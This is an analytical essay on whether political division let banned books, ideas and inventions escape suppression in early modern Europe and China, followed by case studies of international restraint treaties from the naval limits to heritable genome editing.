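Mokyr began his 2005 study of mobility with ten rebels whose ideas, in his view, survived because Europe's rulers were divided. One was Christian Wolff, a philosopher at Halle in Prussia who wanted to base theology on mathematical logic. In 1723 his colleagues persuaded the king that his views endangered the realm, and the king gave Wolff 48 hours to leave or be hanged. Wolff found a post in Marburg, and in 1740 Frederick the Great invited him back. Another of the ten was Pierre Bayle, a French sceptic who lost his post when the authorities closed the Protestant university at Sedan in 1681. He moved to Rotterdam and went on publishing. When the public hangman in Paris burned one of his books, the publicity won it more readers.

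Bernardino Ochino, an Italian friar, fled the Roman Inquisition in the 1540s and reached England by way of Geneva, but had to leave when Mary Tudor took the throne. Zurich and then Poland expelled him, and he died in Moravia. Fleeing could also endanger the people left behind. Bayle's brother died in a French prison, reputedly because the authorities could not catch Bayle himself.

Mokyr calls all ten rebels successful, but Tommaso Campanella spent 27 years in a Neapolitan jail. Petrus Ramus repeatedly fled Paris but returned, and Catholics murdered him there in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572. Mokyr chose the ten because their ideas survived, so they cannot show how often exit worked. He regards thinkers whom the authorities executed, such as Miguel Servetus in Geneva and Giordano Bruno in Rome, as exceptions who had been careless.

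Mokyr gathered biographical data on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750, mainly from scholarly reference works. They moved 3.72 times on average, counting moves within a country as well as across borders. Germans moved 5.09 times and the Swiss 5.56, while the British moved 3.46 times and the French 2.83. The contrast between Germany, with its hundreds of territories, and the large kingdom of France fits the argument. But Italy was also divided, and Italians moved only 3.33 times, less than the average. Their moves were more likely to be between small states, so Italy looks highly mobile only on a measure that counts people who died in another Italian state as exiles, such as a Florentine who died in Venice.

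Mokyr also recorded how many people died outside the state where they were born, and how far they died from their birthplace:

| Born | Average moves | Died in another state | Average distance from birthplace at death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 4.23 | 45% | 341 miles |
| 1500–1550 | 4.82 | 50% | 265 miles |
| 1550–1600 | 3.87 | 46% | 284 miles |
| 1600–1650 | 3.37 | 24% | 257 miles |
| 1650–1700 | 3.31 | 32% | 305 miles |
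| 1700–1750 | 3.62 | 34% | 384 miles |

Mokyr concludes that mobility declined after the sixteenth century because governments gradually realised that persecution was futile, so scholars had less need to flee. The first two measures broadly support him, but the third does not, although he writes that all three show the same trend. People born after 1700 died further from home, on average, than any earlier group. Better transport may explain this, in which case mobility depends on more than persecution.

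He admits to a more basic problem, which is that scholars moved to study, to earn a living, or for personal reasons that included religious and intellectual freedom. He does not think anyone can separate these causes without carefully studying each scholar's life. He therefore counts a student who went to Leiden for the lectures the same as a heretic who went there to stay alive.

The possibility of leaving may also protect people who stay, because a ruler who knows that a philosopher can leave may not bother to threaten him. The number of moves alone therefore cannot confirm or refute Mokyr's argument, since frequent moves could mean that scholars were escaping and infrequent moves could mean that rulers had given up threatening them. Mokyr acknowledges this difficulty.

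The data also can't be used to compare Europe with the empires. Only 24 of the 1,185 people came from the Middle East and Asia. They moved 1.45 times on average, but their biographies contain little information, which would lower the number of recorded moves. Mokyr describes one case, that of the Chinese scholar Chu Shun-shui, who fled after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644. Annam, now part of Vietnam, imprisoned him, and Japan twice refused to let him stay before he became an adviser to one of its lords. His work remained unknown in China until Chinese refugees rediscovered it in Japan after 1898. A Chinese scholar could evidently leave, although with difficulty, but Chu, unlike Bayle, had no way to get his books back to readers at home.

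### Did printers obey the lists of forbidden books?

Catholic censorship provides a more direct test, because a list of forbidden authors has a date and a place of issue. The University of Paris published the first formal list, or index, in 1544, as part of the Church's response to Protestantism. Louvain, Venice, Rome and other cities issued their own over the next forty years. In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2018) identified 2,118 authors on these lists and looked for them in a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. The listed authors had written about 96,000 of these editions, or 13.5%.

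To measure the effect of an index, the researchers compared the change in how often printers published the listed authors after it appeared with the change for unlisted authors over the same decades. A war that cut all printing by a tenth would have affected both groups, so the researchers would not have mistaken that drop for an effect of the index. For each index, they studied cities within 500 kilometres of the city that issued it, and they allowed for lasting differences between authors and between cities.

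After the Paris index, the chance that a given city printed a given listed author in a decade fell by 1.5 percentage points, or 23%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 5%. The number of editions by listed authors fell by more than two thirds relative to other authors, though the estimates for editions varied more between indexes. The indexes of Louvain, Venice and Parma also reduced the chance of publication. The evidence for Parma is weaker because its listed authors were already on a different trend from other authors before the index appeared.

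The Portuguese index had no detectable effect, and the Spanish one had a weak effect. This does not show that censorship failed in Spain, because the Spanish Inquisition dated from 1478 and printers there had hardly published such authors even before the index. Measuring a fall in printing will not detect a ban that was already working before the period studied.

The indexes had larger effects in cities under the same government as the issuing city than in other cities. This is some of the best evidence that the absence of a common authority limited suppression. Rome considered its own index binding on all Catholics, but Spain's inquisitors never accepted that, and France and most of Germany did not adopt it. The rulers of Bavaria and Portugal adopted it by their own edicts.

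Enforcement was not the only reason printers complied. Becker and colleagues used the share of nearby places named after saints as a rough measure of local piety, and found that printers in more pious areas generally complied more. Shared belief could therefore lead printers in several states to drop the same author without any government forcing them.

The indexes also hurt printers' businesses. In most regions studied, firms that had published authors who were later forbidden became 30% to 50% less likely to print anything afterwards. Around Venice and Rome, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

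According to Comino, Galasso and Graziano, in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Venetian printers faced very little censorship until 1547, when a sudden shift in the European balance of power changed the Republic's relations with the Papal State. Diplomacy could thus lead two independent governments to start suppressing the same books.

None of these estimates measures how the forbidden authors fared across Europe as a whole. If a Paris printer dropped a book and an Amsterdam printer took it up, the index would have succeeded in Paris without making the book any rarer. Older histories describe such shifts to Holland, but also to Lyon and Montpellier, which had the same king as Paris. Some of the trade therefore escaped the Paris theologians without leaving France.

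Becker and colleagues also asked whether censorship drove away talented people. They recorded where 32,156 notable Europeans were born and died, and compared this with what 7,495 towns printed. A town that printed 1% more forbidden books in one decade attracted 0.041% more famous people in the next, after allowing for how much it printed in total. At that rate, a town that doubled its forbidden books would attract roughly 3% more famous people. The link was strongest for academics, and for books in everyday languages rather than Latin.

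This improves on Mokyr's count because it connects people's movements to local censorship. It does not prove that scholars came for the freedom, because a rich trading city with a good university might attract both scholars and daring printers. In a later summary, *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022), Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert nevertheless conclude that the Church suppressed dissent in some areas and lost creative people from them as a result.

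### What censorship did to Italian scholarship

Italy had Europe's leading scholars in the fifteenth century and had fallen far behind by the eighteenth. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to work out how much of this decline was due to censorship. They collected data on nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted the editions of each scholar's work in today's library catalogues. The table shows the number for the median scholar, the one in the middle of the ranking:

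| Period | Italy | Great Britain and Ireland | All Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 15 | 27 |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 77 | 53 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 146 | 61 |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 210 | 59 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 137 | 51 |

The Church mostly censored prominent authors. Among scholars of 1470–1539, the median censored author had about 13 times as many editions as the median Italian scholar. By 1680–1749 the ratio had fallen to about six. Blasutto and de la Croix think the most talented people had moved to safer subjects, as the capable Roman mathematician Michelangelo Ricci did when he gave up mathematics and became an authority on Church law. They accept that a change in whom the Church chose to censor could have produced the same pattern.

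The estimate of what would have happened without censorship comes from a model with two kinds of books: compliant ones, which agree with the Church's teaching, and revolutionary ones, which do not. Scholars read what the previous generation printed, keep the best idea of each kind and add something of their own. Printers then publish whichever kind is better. If revolutionary books are scarce, the next generation has fewer good revolutionary ideas to build on, so printers produce even fewer such books.

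In this model, the share of printers producing revolutionary books changes from one generation to the next as follows:

m′ = (1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²]

- m is the share in this generation, and m′ is the share in the next.
- β is the fraction of revolutionary books that the Church removes.

With no censorship, β is 0 and the tipping point is 50%. The share of printers producing revolutionary books grows if it is above the tipping point and shrinks if it is below. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the Church removed 18% of revolutionary books, which raises the tipping point to about 55%. They put the revolutionary share at about 52% just before censorship began. In their model, that share fell to 29% by the early eighteenth century, but would have grown to 62% without censorship.

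They conclude that the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher without censorship. In the model, it rises from 4.2 to 6.0, so a typical scholar would have had about six times as many publications. This roughly matches the actual gap between British and Italian scholars in the last row of the table. About half the effect comes from talent moving into compliant work, and the rest from the loss of the books. Under other assumptions, the 43% estimate ranges from 27% to 59%. By the same method, avoiding the fall in Italian incomes would have raised the average log by only 12%.

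The effect is this large because Italy's starting share, 52%, lies between the two tipping points, where a modest amount of censorship reverses the direction of change. If the true share had been 48%, revolutionary work would have declined even without an index. Nobody can observe that share directly, so Blasutto and de la Croix infer it from the number of censored authors and how much scholars published. The model also has a single economy, so it leaves out foreign books smuggled into Italy and scholars who left.

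A check against Great Britain is more reassuring. The researchers ran the model with less knowledge at the start and no censorship, and the result came fairly close to the British figures, which they had used only to set the starting point. But England licensed its printers for most of the period before 1695, so treating it as free of censorship is a simplification.

Blasutto and de la Croix suggest that the Church could not censor more heavily because Italy was divided into several states, any of which might have started to protect authors and publishers if Rome had pushed too hard. If so, political fragmentation limited censorship, but in their model even a ban that misses more than four fifths of its targets can ruin a field of study over several generations.

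### Galileo's last book

Censorship could thus do great damage in Italy while the forbidden work continued elsewhere. After Galileo's trial in 1633, for example, the Inquisition confined him to his house near Florence and banned the printing of anything he had written or might write. While confined, he completed his last book, the *Discorsi*, a study of motion and the strength of materials that became one of the founding works of modern physics. A friend who inquired in Venice learned that the ban applied there too, although the city had its own government.

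The Dutch publisher Louis Elzevir printed the book in Leiden in 1638. Galileo protected himself by pretending, in a dedication to a French diplomat, that he had not expected it to be published. About fifty copies reached Rome's booksellers early in 1639 and sold quickly. The Inquisition does not seem to have punished him for it.

The Inquisition had authority over Galileo and his neighbours but not over Elzevir, so the ban kept Italian printers from publishing the book but did not stop Elzevir. The book sold even in Rome, as one would expect from Mokyr's argument. Galileo was not a typical author, however. He was the most famous scientist in Europe, he had admirers abroad who were eager to help him, and he had already made most of the discoveries.

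Censorship might also have led younger or less famous people to choose another subject. Mokyr's *On the Origins of the Industrial Revolution* mentions the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista della Porta, who experimented with incubators for hatching chickens until the Inquisition accused him of sorcery in 1588 and he abandoned the work. A foreign publisher could print a finished manuscript but could not continue an experiment that its inventor had stopped. Della Porta's case is also unusual in this literature because it involves a practical technique. The technique was not lost when he stopped, since other people could still build incubators and Egyptians had hatched eggs in ovens for centuries.

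In Blasutto and de la Croix's data, the number of published scholars hardly changed in Italy between 1540–1609 and 1680–1749, but it more than doubled in the rest of Europe. Censorship therefore seems to have worked locally but failed across the continent.

The Church kept banning books despite Italy's decline. It lost little revenue when physics flourished in Leiden, and it issued the last edition of its Index of Forbidden Books in 1948, almost four centuries after the first Roman index.

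### Invention in united and divided China

China's own history allows a comparison of unity and division within one civilisation. Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, made this comparison in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), using a database of 10,350 Chinese inventions drawn from the 27 volumes on Chinese science that Joseph Needham and his colleagues compiled. Huang said in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation* that he and his Chinese collaborators spent six years turning the volumes into data, with some 40 research assistants. They then divided the number of inventions in each period by the population.

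Inventions per head in China peaked between the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 and the Sui dynasty's reunification of the country in the late sixth century. Huang calls this period China's "European moment" because rival kingdoms fought one another, governments changed often, and people and ideas moved freely. He says he had no earlier opinion about the period.

Huang attributes the later decline to the civil service examination, which the Sui introduced. It drew ambitious men into government, taught them to think alike and left few other routes to power. The examination was largely fair. Huang and a colleague found that family background had no effect on results in the first two rounds, where examiners did not know the candidates' names. This fairness may have made the examination more effective at drawing talent away from other work than a corrupt one would have been.

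This mechanism works without a ban, because a young man who spends twenty years studying the Confucian classics does not become an inventor. Huang's data therefore support the claim that division helped creativity, but provide very little evidence about whether division defeated bans. It is also hard to separate the effects of division from those of the examination in these data, because the examination arrived at about the same time as reunification. Later periods in which rival Chinese states all used the examination would make a better test.

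The result is sensitive to the population figures. If a period has 100 known inventions and 50 million people, it has two inventions per million. If war and migration keep half the population off the tax registers, a historian who trusts the registers will calculate four per million. This error is a real risk for the years after the Han, when the official count fell from more than 50 million people to about 16 million. Scholars' attempts to correct such figures are uncertain. Needham's volumes also depend on which texts survived, and an invention may be much older than the first text that mentions it.

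The most obvious objection is the Song dynasty (960–1279), which produced or developed gunpowder, printing and the compass under what Huang describes as a unified empire. He replies that the earlier divided period still scores higher when he weights inventions by importance, partly because of its advances in mathematics. He might also have questioned whether the Song were unified. They shared the region with northern rivals of similar strength, paid some of them for peace and lost northern China to one of them in 1127, which makes the Song a poor example of a unified empire for this comparison.

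In *What Rose and Fell in Imperial China?*, the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui (2025) critiques Huang's account, including its central subjects of state strength, the examination and inventiveness. She had argued in an earlier book that China was not destined for unity under an authoritarian empire, and that Europe's division was also partly an accident. If she is right, unity and division depended on wars and political choices that could also have affected invention directly. A comparison of inventions before and after reunification would then mix the effects of political unity with those of other changes.

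### Why Europe stayed divided

Other scholars argue that geography made unity more likely in China than in Europe. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues tested Jared Diamond's version of this idea with a computer simulation. They divided the world into more than 65,000 hexagonal cells, each starting as a separate state in 1000 BCE. In every five-year step, fighting was more likely to break out in fertile cells. The state with more resources was more likely to win, and the winner took the disputed cell. Border cells sometimes broke away. Mountains, seas and extreme temperatures made conquest harder.

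The researchers ran the simulation thirty times, up to the year 1500. They measured unity by adding the squares of each state's share of a region, which gives 1 for a single empire and 0.2 for five equal states. China passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and ended close to 1, while Europe remained at about 0.2. When they removed all the natural obstacles, Europe unified too, a few centuries after China. Mountains alone could account for the difference, and so could the large fertile plain of northern China, which gave one state the resources to conquer its neighbours.

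The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected to Diamond that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China's traditional farming regions lies above 1,000 metres, compared with roughly 6% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues answer that the position of the mountains matters more than their number. The Alps and the Pyrenees separate large populated regions, while China's highest land lies mostly to the south and west of its central plain.

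The simulation suggests that Europe did not need an unusually inventive or freedom-loving culture to remain divided. It does not show how division then affected Europe, because it models only which armies conquered which territories and leaves out invention and censorship.

### Rival explanations for growth

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Hoffman explains Europe's military success by comparing its wars to a tournament in which rulers spent heavily to win glory and territory. They learned from each war, copied whatever worked and steadily improved their guns and ships. The same rivalry undermined the ban on the crossbow. But it explains conquest better than the rise of factories, and constant war would have produced better cannon even if no one had tried to ban them.

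Kenneth Pomeranz gives political division a much smaller role. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until well into the eighteenth century. In his account, Britain then pulled ahead largely because it had conveniently located coal and could obtain cotton, sugar and other goods that took a lot of land to produce from the Americas. Defenders of the states system can reply that competition between European states drove them to acquire colonies. But the benefit would then have come from conquest rather than from inventors' freedom to cross borders.

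Eighteenth-century India suggests that political division alone is not enough to bring about industrialisation. As Mughal power collapsed, the Marathas, Mysore, Hyderabad and other states fought and competed with one another. They hired European officers, and Indian weavers made cotton cloth that Europeans had spent decades trying to keep out of their markets. None of these states industrialised. However, they had little time to do so, since the British East India Company took control of Bengal after 1757 and conquered or dominated most of the others within about sixty years. Nobody has assembled the evidence on whether Indian rulers could suppress a technique that their neighbours allowed.

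Mokyr has widened his explanation. In *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), he and the economists Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini emphasise how people cooperated. Chinese society relied heavily on clans, whose members claimed a common ancestor, while Europeans more often formed corporations of unrelated people, such as towns, universities, monasteries and guilds. These corporations governed themselves, so this account gives more weight to divided power within states than to the number of states.

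### The shortage of data on bans

Most of this evidence measures how much people invented, published or earned. That helps in deciding whether division aided growth, but it doesn't show whether bans worked, since a society can invent a great deal while enforcing its bans and may invent very little even if it has none. Huang's database doesn't record whether an emperor had prohibited an invention. The data on English patents, which rose with competition between cities, don't record bans either. A count of inventions would also miss the Ming ban on private seafaring, because merchants broke it for generations in ships that builders already knew how to make.

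The studies of the indexes come closest to measuring a ban. They record what the authorities prohibited, when, and whether printers obeyed. But books are the easiest case for the claim that bans failed, because they cross borders more easily than machines, so even a precise estimate for books would be a poor guide to how long a divided continent could keep a large machine out of use.

Becker and colleagues' catalogue covers printing across Europe, so a researcher could also use it to count all the editions of forbidden authors, wherever they appeared, and see whether the total fell after each index or whether printing merely moved. To study bans on machines, a researcher would first have to search the records of guilds and town councils for every prohibition, including those that nobody challenged, and then find out whether anyone used the machine in the same town ten or fifty years later,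 and whether anyone used it across the border.

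## Restraint agreed between rival states since 1900

A treaty can have the same effect as an emperor's order if enough governments sign and keep it. The signatories also need some protection against cheats, which the pope could not offer kings who gave up the crossbow. Since 1900, governments have tried many times to solve that problem by agreement. Because they wrote down their limits, their record is easier to check than that of the guilds.

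Each party to such an agreement may do best if it cheats while the others comply. A simple condition describes when a government that cares only about its own advantage will keep a limit:

pL > G

- G is what the government would gain by secretly breaking the limit.
- p is the chance that the others find out.
- L is what it would lose if they did, for instance because they start building too or stop trading with it.

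Suppose that secret battleships would benefit a navy by 10 units, and that rivals who discovered them would respond in ways that harmed it by 15. If the chance of discovery is 90%, the expected harm is 13.5, which exceeds the benefit, so the navy complies. If a weapon with the same benefit and potential harm can be made in an ordinary vaccine factory, and the chance of discovery is only 20%, the expected harm is 3, so the government cheats. Negotiators can try to make cheating easier to detect or increase the penalty for it. They can also choose to restrict something that few governments want.

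Five well-known cases differ widely on these points:

| Case | Parties | What they gave up | Verification | Known cheating | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Five naval powers | Extra battleships, later other warships | Notices to one another; no inspectors | Oversized cruisers | 1922–1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all states | Germ and toxin weapons | None | Large Soviet programme | Since 1975 |
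| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 states | Nuclear weapons, for all but five | International inspectors | Iraq, Libya and North Korea, among others | Since 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol | Every state | Chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports; air measurements | Smuggling; illegal production in China | Since 1989 |
| Heritable genome editing | No global treaty; many national bans | Pregnancies with edited embryos | No international system | Births in China, 2018 | Some bans since the 1990s |

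### Limits on battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could barely afford. At a conference in Washington in 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), including some still under construction, if the others made similar cuts. The treaty signed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also limited the size of new ships and largely stopped their construction for ten years.

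The treaty provided for no inspectors, but each government had to tell the others when it began building a ship and how large the ship would be. This was nearly enough for battleships, because they took years to build in a few large yards where foreign naval attachés could follow the work. The treaty also barred shipyards in the five countries from building warships above the limits for foreign customers, and barred the governments from selling their surplus warships to other navies.

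The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies began competing to build 10,000-ton cruisers. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept them. Governments could also understate a ship's weight more easily than they could hide the ship. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put in at Gibraltar for repairs after a fuel explosion, and the British discovered that she was well over the limit.

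The system ended through Japan's open withdrawal, not through cheating. Japan's naval leaders resented their smaller quota, and in December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. The main limits expired at the end of 1936. The agreement had lasted less than fifteen years, but during that time rival powers did without ships that their admirals badly wanted. It held because violations were easy to detect and each treasury wanted to save money. Easy detection could not keep Japan in the treaty once its government valued a larger fleet more than it feared an arms race.

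### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile use. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969, when officials regarded them as unpredictable, slow to act and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that cheap germ weapons would help weaker states more than strong ones.

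The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A government that suspects another of violating it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that took formal custody of the treaty, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

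In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme, but they learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

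Former participants have said they believed the United States was cheating too. Without inspections, the American government could not convincingly prove that it had stopped. Weak verification therefore protects cheats and also leaves honest governments unable to reassure their rivals.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, unpaid weapons scientists might have gone to work for other governments, so from 1994 the United States, the European Union and Japan helped to pay for civilian research projects that kept many of them employed at home. This resembled the buy-out of guilds that Desmet and colleagues describe, except that foreign governments paid and the aim was to stop knowledge from spreading.

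The ban has lasted half a century, but mostly among governments that had little use for the weapons. The US State Department has judged in recent reports that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes. Because of the moral objection, however, no government openly claims a right to such weapons, so a state that wants them must work in secret, which makes it harder to test them or train an army to use them.

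### Nuclear weapons for five states and not the rest

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, treats its members unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate disarmament. In return for a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology, the other members agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities.

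President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who has surveyed cases of technological restraint, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments began or considered, most of which they abandoned. The treaty was only part of the reason, since some governments gave up because of cost or domestic politics.

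Several things reduced the pressure of rivalry. Countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead of their own nuclear bomb. The United States also threatened allies that seemed to want both protection and a bomb, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear weapons work. Reactors and enrichment plants need unusual materials and equipment that few countries make. After India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 test, the main exporters began to coordinate their export controls.

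Exit and leakage still did great damage. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the European uranium-enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which helped the country build a nuclear bomb, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Inspectors also missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. They learned its extent after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state can decide whether to accept it.

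The treaty is now under severe strain. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that in May its members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at their periodic review. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The five recognised nuclear states quarrelled over one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. New START, which had limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had already expired.

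In November, Iranian legislators were discussing withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said parliament would quickly pass a law to leave once the country's leaders decided to withdraw, according to *Fars* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice.

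Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the NPT with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but notes that progress on disarmament has been much harder. These results are connected, because the treaty helped powerful states keep others from getting a weapon that they kept themselves. Those states supported it with sanctions, security guarantees and sometimes bombing. The treaty therefore lies between an agreement among equals and an imperial order. It shows that a limit can hold for decades in most countries without a world government, but not that the strongest rivals will give up a weapon they consider vital.

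### How CFCs became unprofitable to keep

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap and stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1970s chemists warned that they would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a schedule for cutting CFC production, and later amendments tightened it into a phase-out. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, 46 countries ratified the protocol at first, including the major producers. Every country had ratified it by 2009.

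CFCs damage the ozone layer equally wherever they are released, so a country outside the treaty could have taken over the business that members gave up. To prevent this, the negotiators barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and threatened to extend the ban to goods made with them. Poorer countries received extra time and money to change their factories. OECD analysts describe the trade restrictions as new in environmental law.

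These rules reversed the usual effect of rivalry. In the river story, the eastern prince profits because the western prince has banned the mill. Under the Montreal Protocol, the eastern prince would have lost his western customers. Staying out meant losing more trade with each country that joined, so small producers had little reason to do so once the largest markets had joined.

The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, also had reason to cooperate. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), its profits from CFCs were falling, and it expected international regulation to create more profitable markets for alternatives. Other producing countries, including Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union, resisted regulation at first. DuPont had reason to prefer a worldwide rule to an American one because a worldwide rule would also limit its foreign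 competitors.

Dialogue Earth considers the evidence weak for the usual account that public concern and newly invented substitutes made the Montreal Protocol possible. In an American poll taken a few months after the United States signed the treaty, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of those asked expressed serious concern. Companies had identified several possible substitutes in the 1970s but had little reason to build factories for them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. The prospect of a ban helped to change that, and the substitutes later made the ban easy to keep.

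*Critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) contrasts the end of almost 95% of CFC use with the treaty's long delay in phasing out methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for strawberry growers and others for about another decade. The treaty and its members were the same in both cases. Gareau argues that CFC producers had unusually good economic opportunities, which made their case a poor guide to what such treaties normally achieve.

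Illegal trade and production of CFCs continued for years. In the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs into the United States from countries that could still make them, partly to refill the air conditioners of older cars. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, were rising although governments had reported almost no production. Using air measurements taken hundreds of kilometres away in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China without inspecting any factories. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

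The Montreal Protocol still allows factories to use some ozone-destroying chemicals as ingredients for other products, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that more of these chemicals are escaping than scientists had expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these emissions, together with debris from space, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years. Even so, the protocol is the best example of governments almost eliminating a profitable technology by agreement.

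### Editing the genes of future generations

Gene editing can treat a patient by changing cells in the liver or blood. If a clinic edits an embryo, the child may pass the changes on to later generations. No comprehensive global treaty forbids such heritable editing. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* explains that recommendations from international bodies have force only where national authorities adopt them. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of 96 countries, found that 75 had separately prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Five of those allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice.

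The best-known violation came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other governments learned of his work largely because he chose to publicize it. Secret embryo editing at a clinic would be much harder to detect than banned work at a shipyard or a chemical plant.

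The restraint has survived mainly because few people have had a strong reason to break it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that editing could benefit fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States among couples who would otherwise pass a genetic disease to every embryo. Most other couples at risk can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing may also change only some of an embryo's cells, so a doctor who tests a few can't be sure about the rest. The Broad Institute, which licenses important editing tools, forbids licensees to use them on inherited genes.

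States have almost no rivalry over heritable human genome editing, because a country that forgoes it loses no tax revenue or military strength. Scientists also widely agree that the technique is too risky to use at present. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), three gene-therapy organisations repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium.

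Investors are now testing how firm these rules are. The American ban depends on a passage of about a hundred words that Congress has added to its spending bills each year for about a decade. According to Undark, the start-up Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and the co-founder of another company has suggested running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. A third company, Origin Genomics, says it will work only in the United States. Stein (2026) reported in September, in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, that the company hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

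South Africa was briefly another possible destination for research on heritable genome editing. Its research ethics council issued guidelines in May 2024 that allowed for eventual clinical trials, then withdrew them in July 2025. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, 2025) defends the guidelines and argues that critics misrepresented them. It also blames the council for consulting little beyond research ethics committees, which left the rules with few defenders. No treaty or foreign army forced the withdrawal, so shared objections among scholars and officials can be enough to keep a country from permitting the work, at least while the businesses that would go there are small.

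This is the weakest evidence of the five, because the technique is immature and there has been little temptation to use it. Ben Hurlbut, a science policy scholar quoted by Undark, expects that if some parents had their children enhanced, others would feel pressure to follow. If editing could reliably raise intelligence, governments might feel the same pressure. Many scientists doubt that it could, since intelligence depends on large numbers of genes as well as upbringing.

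### Maas's list of technologies that states gave up

Maas also describes cases in which a single government, company or committee gave up a technology without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee refused to support OGAS, a plan for a national computer network.

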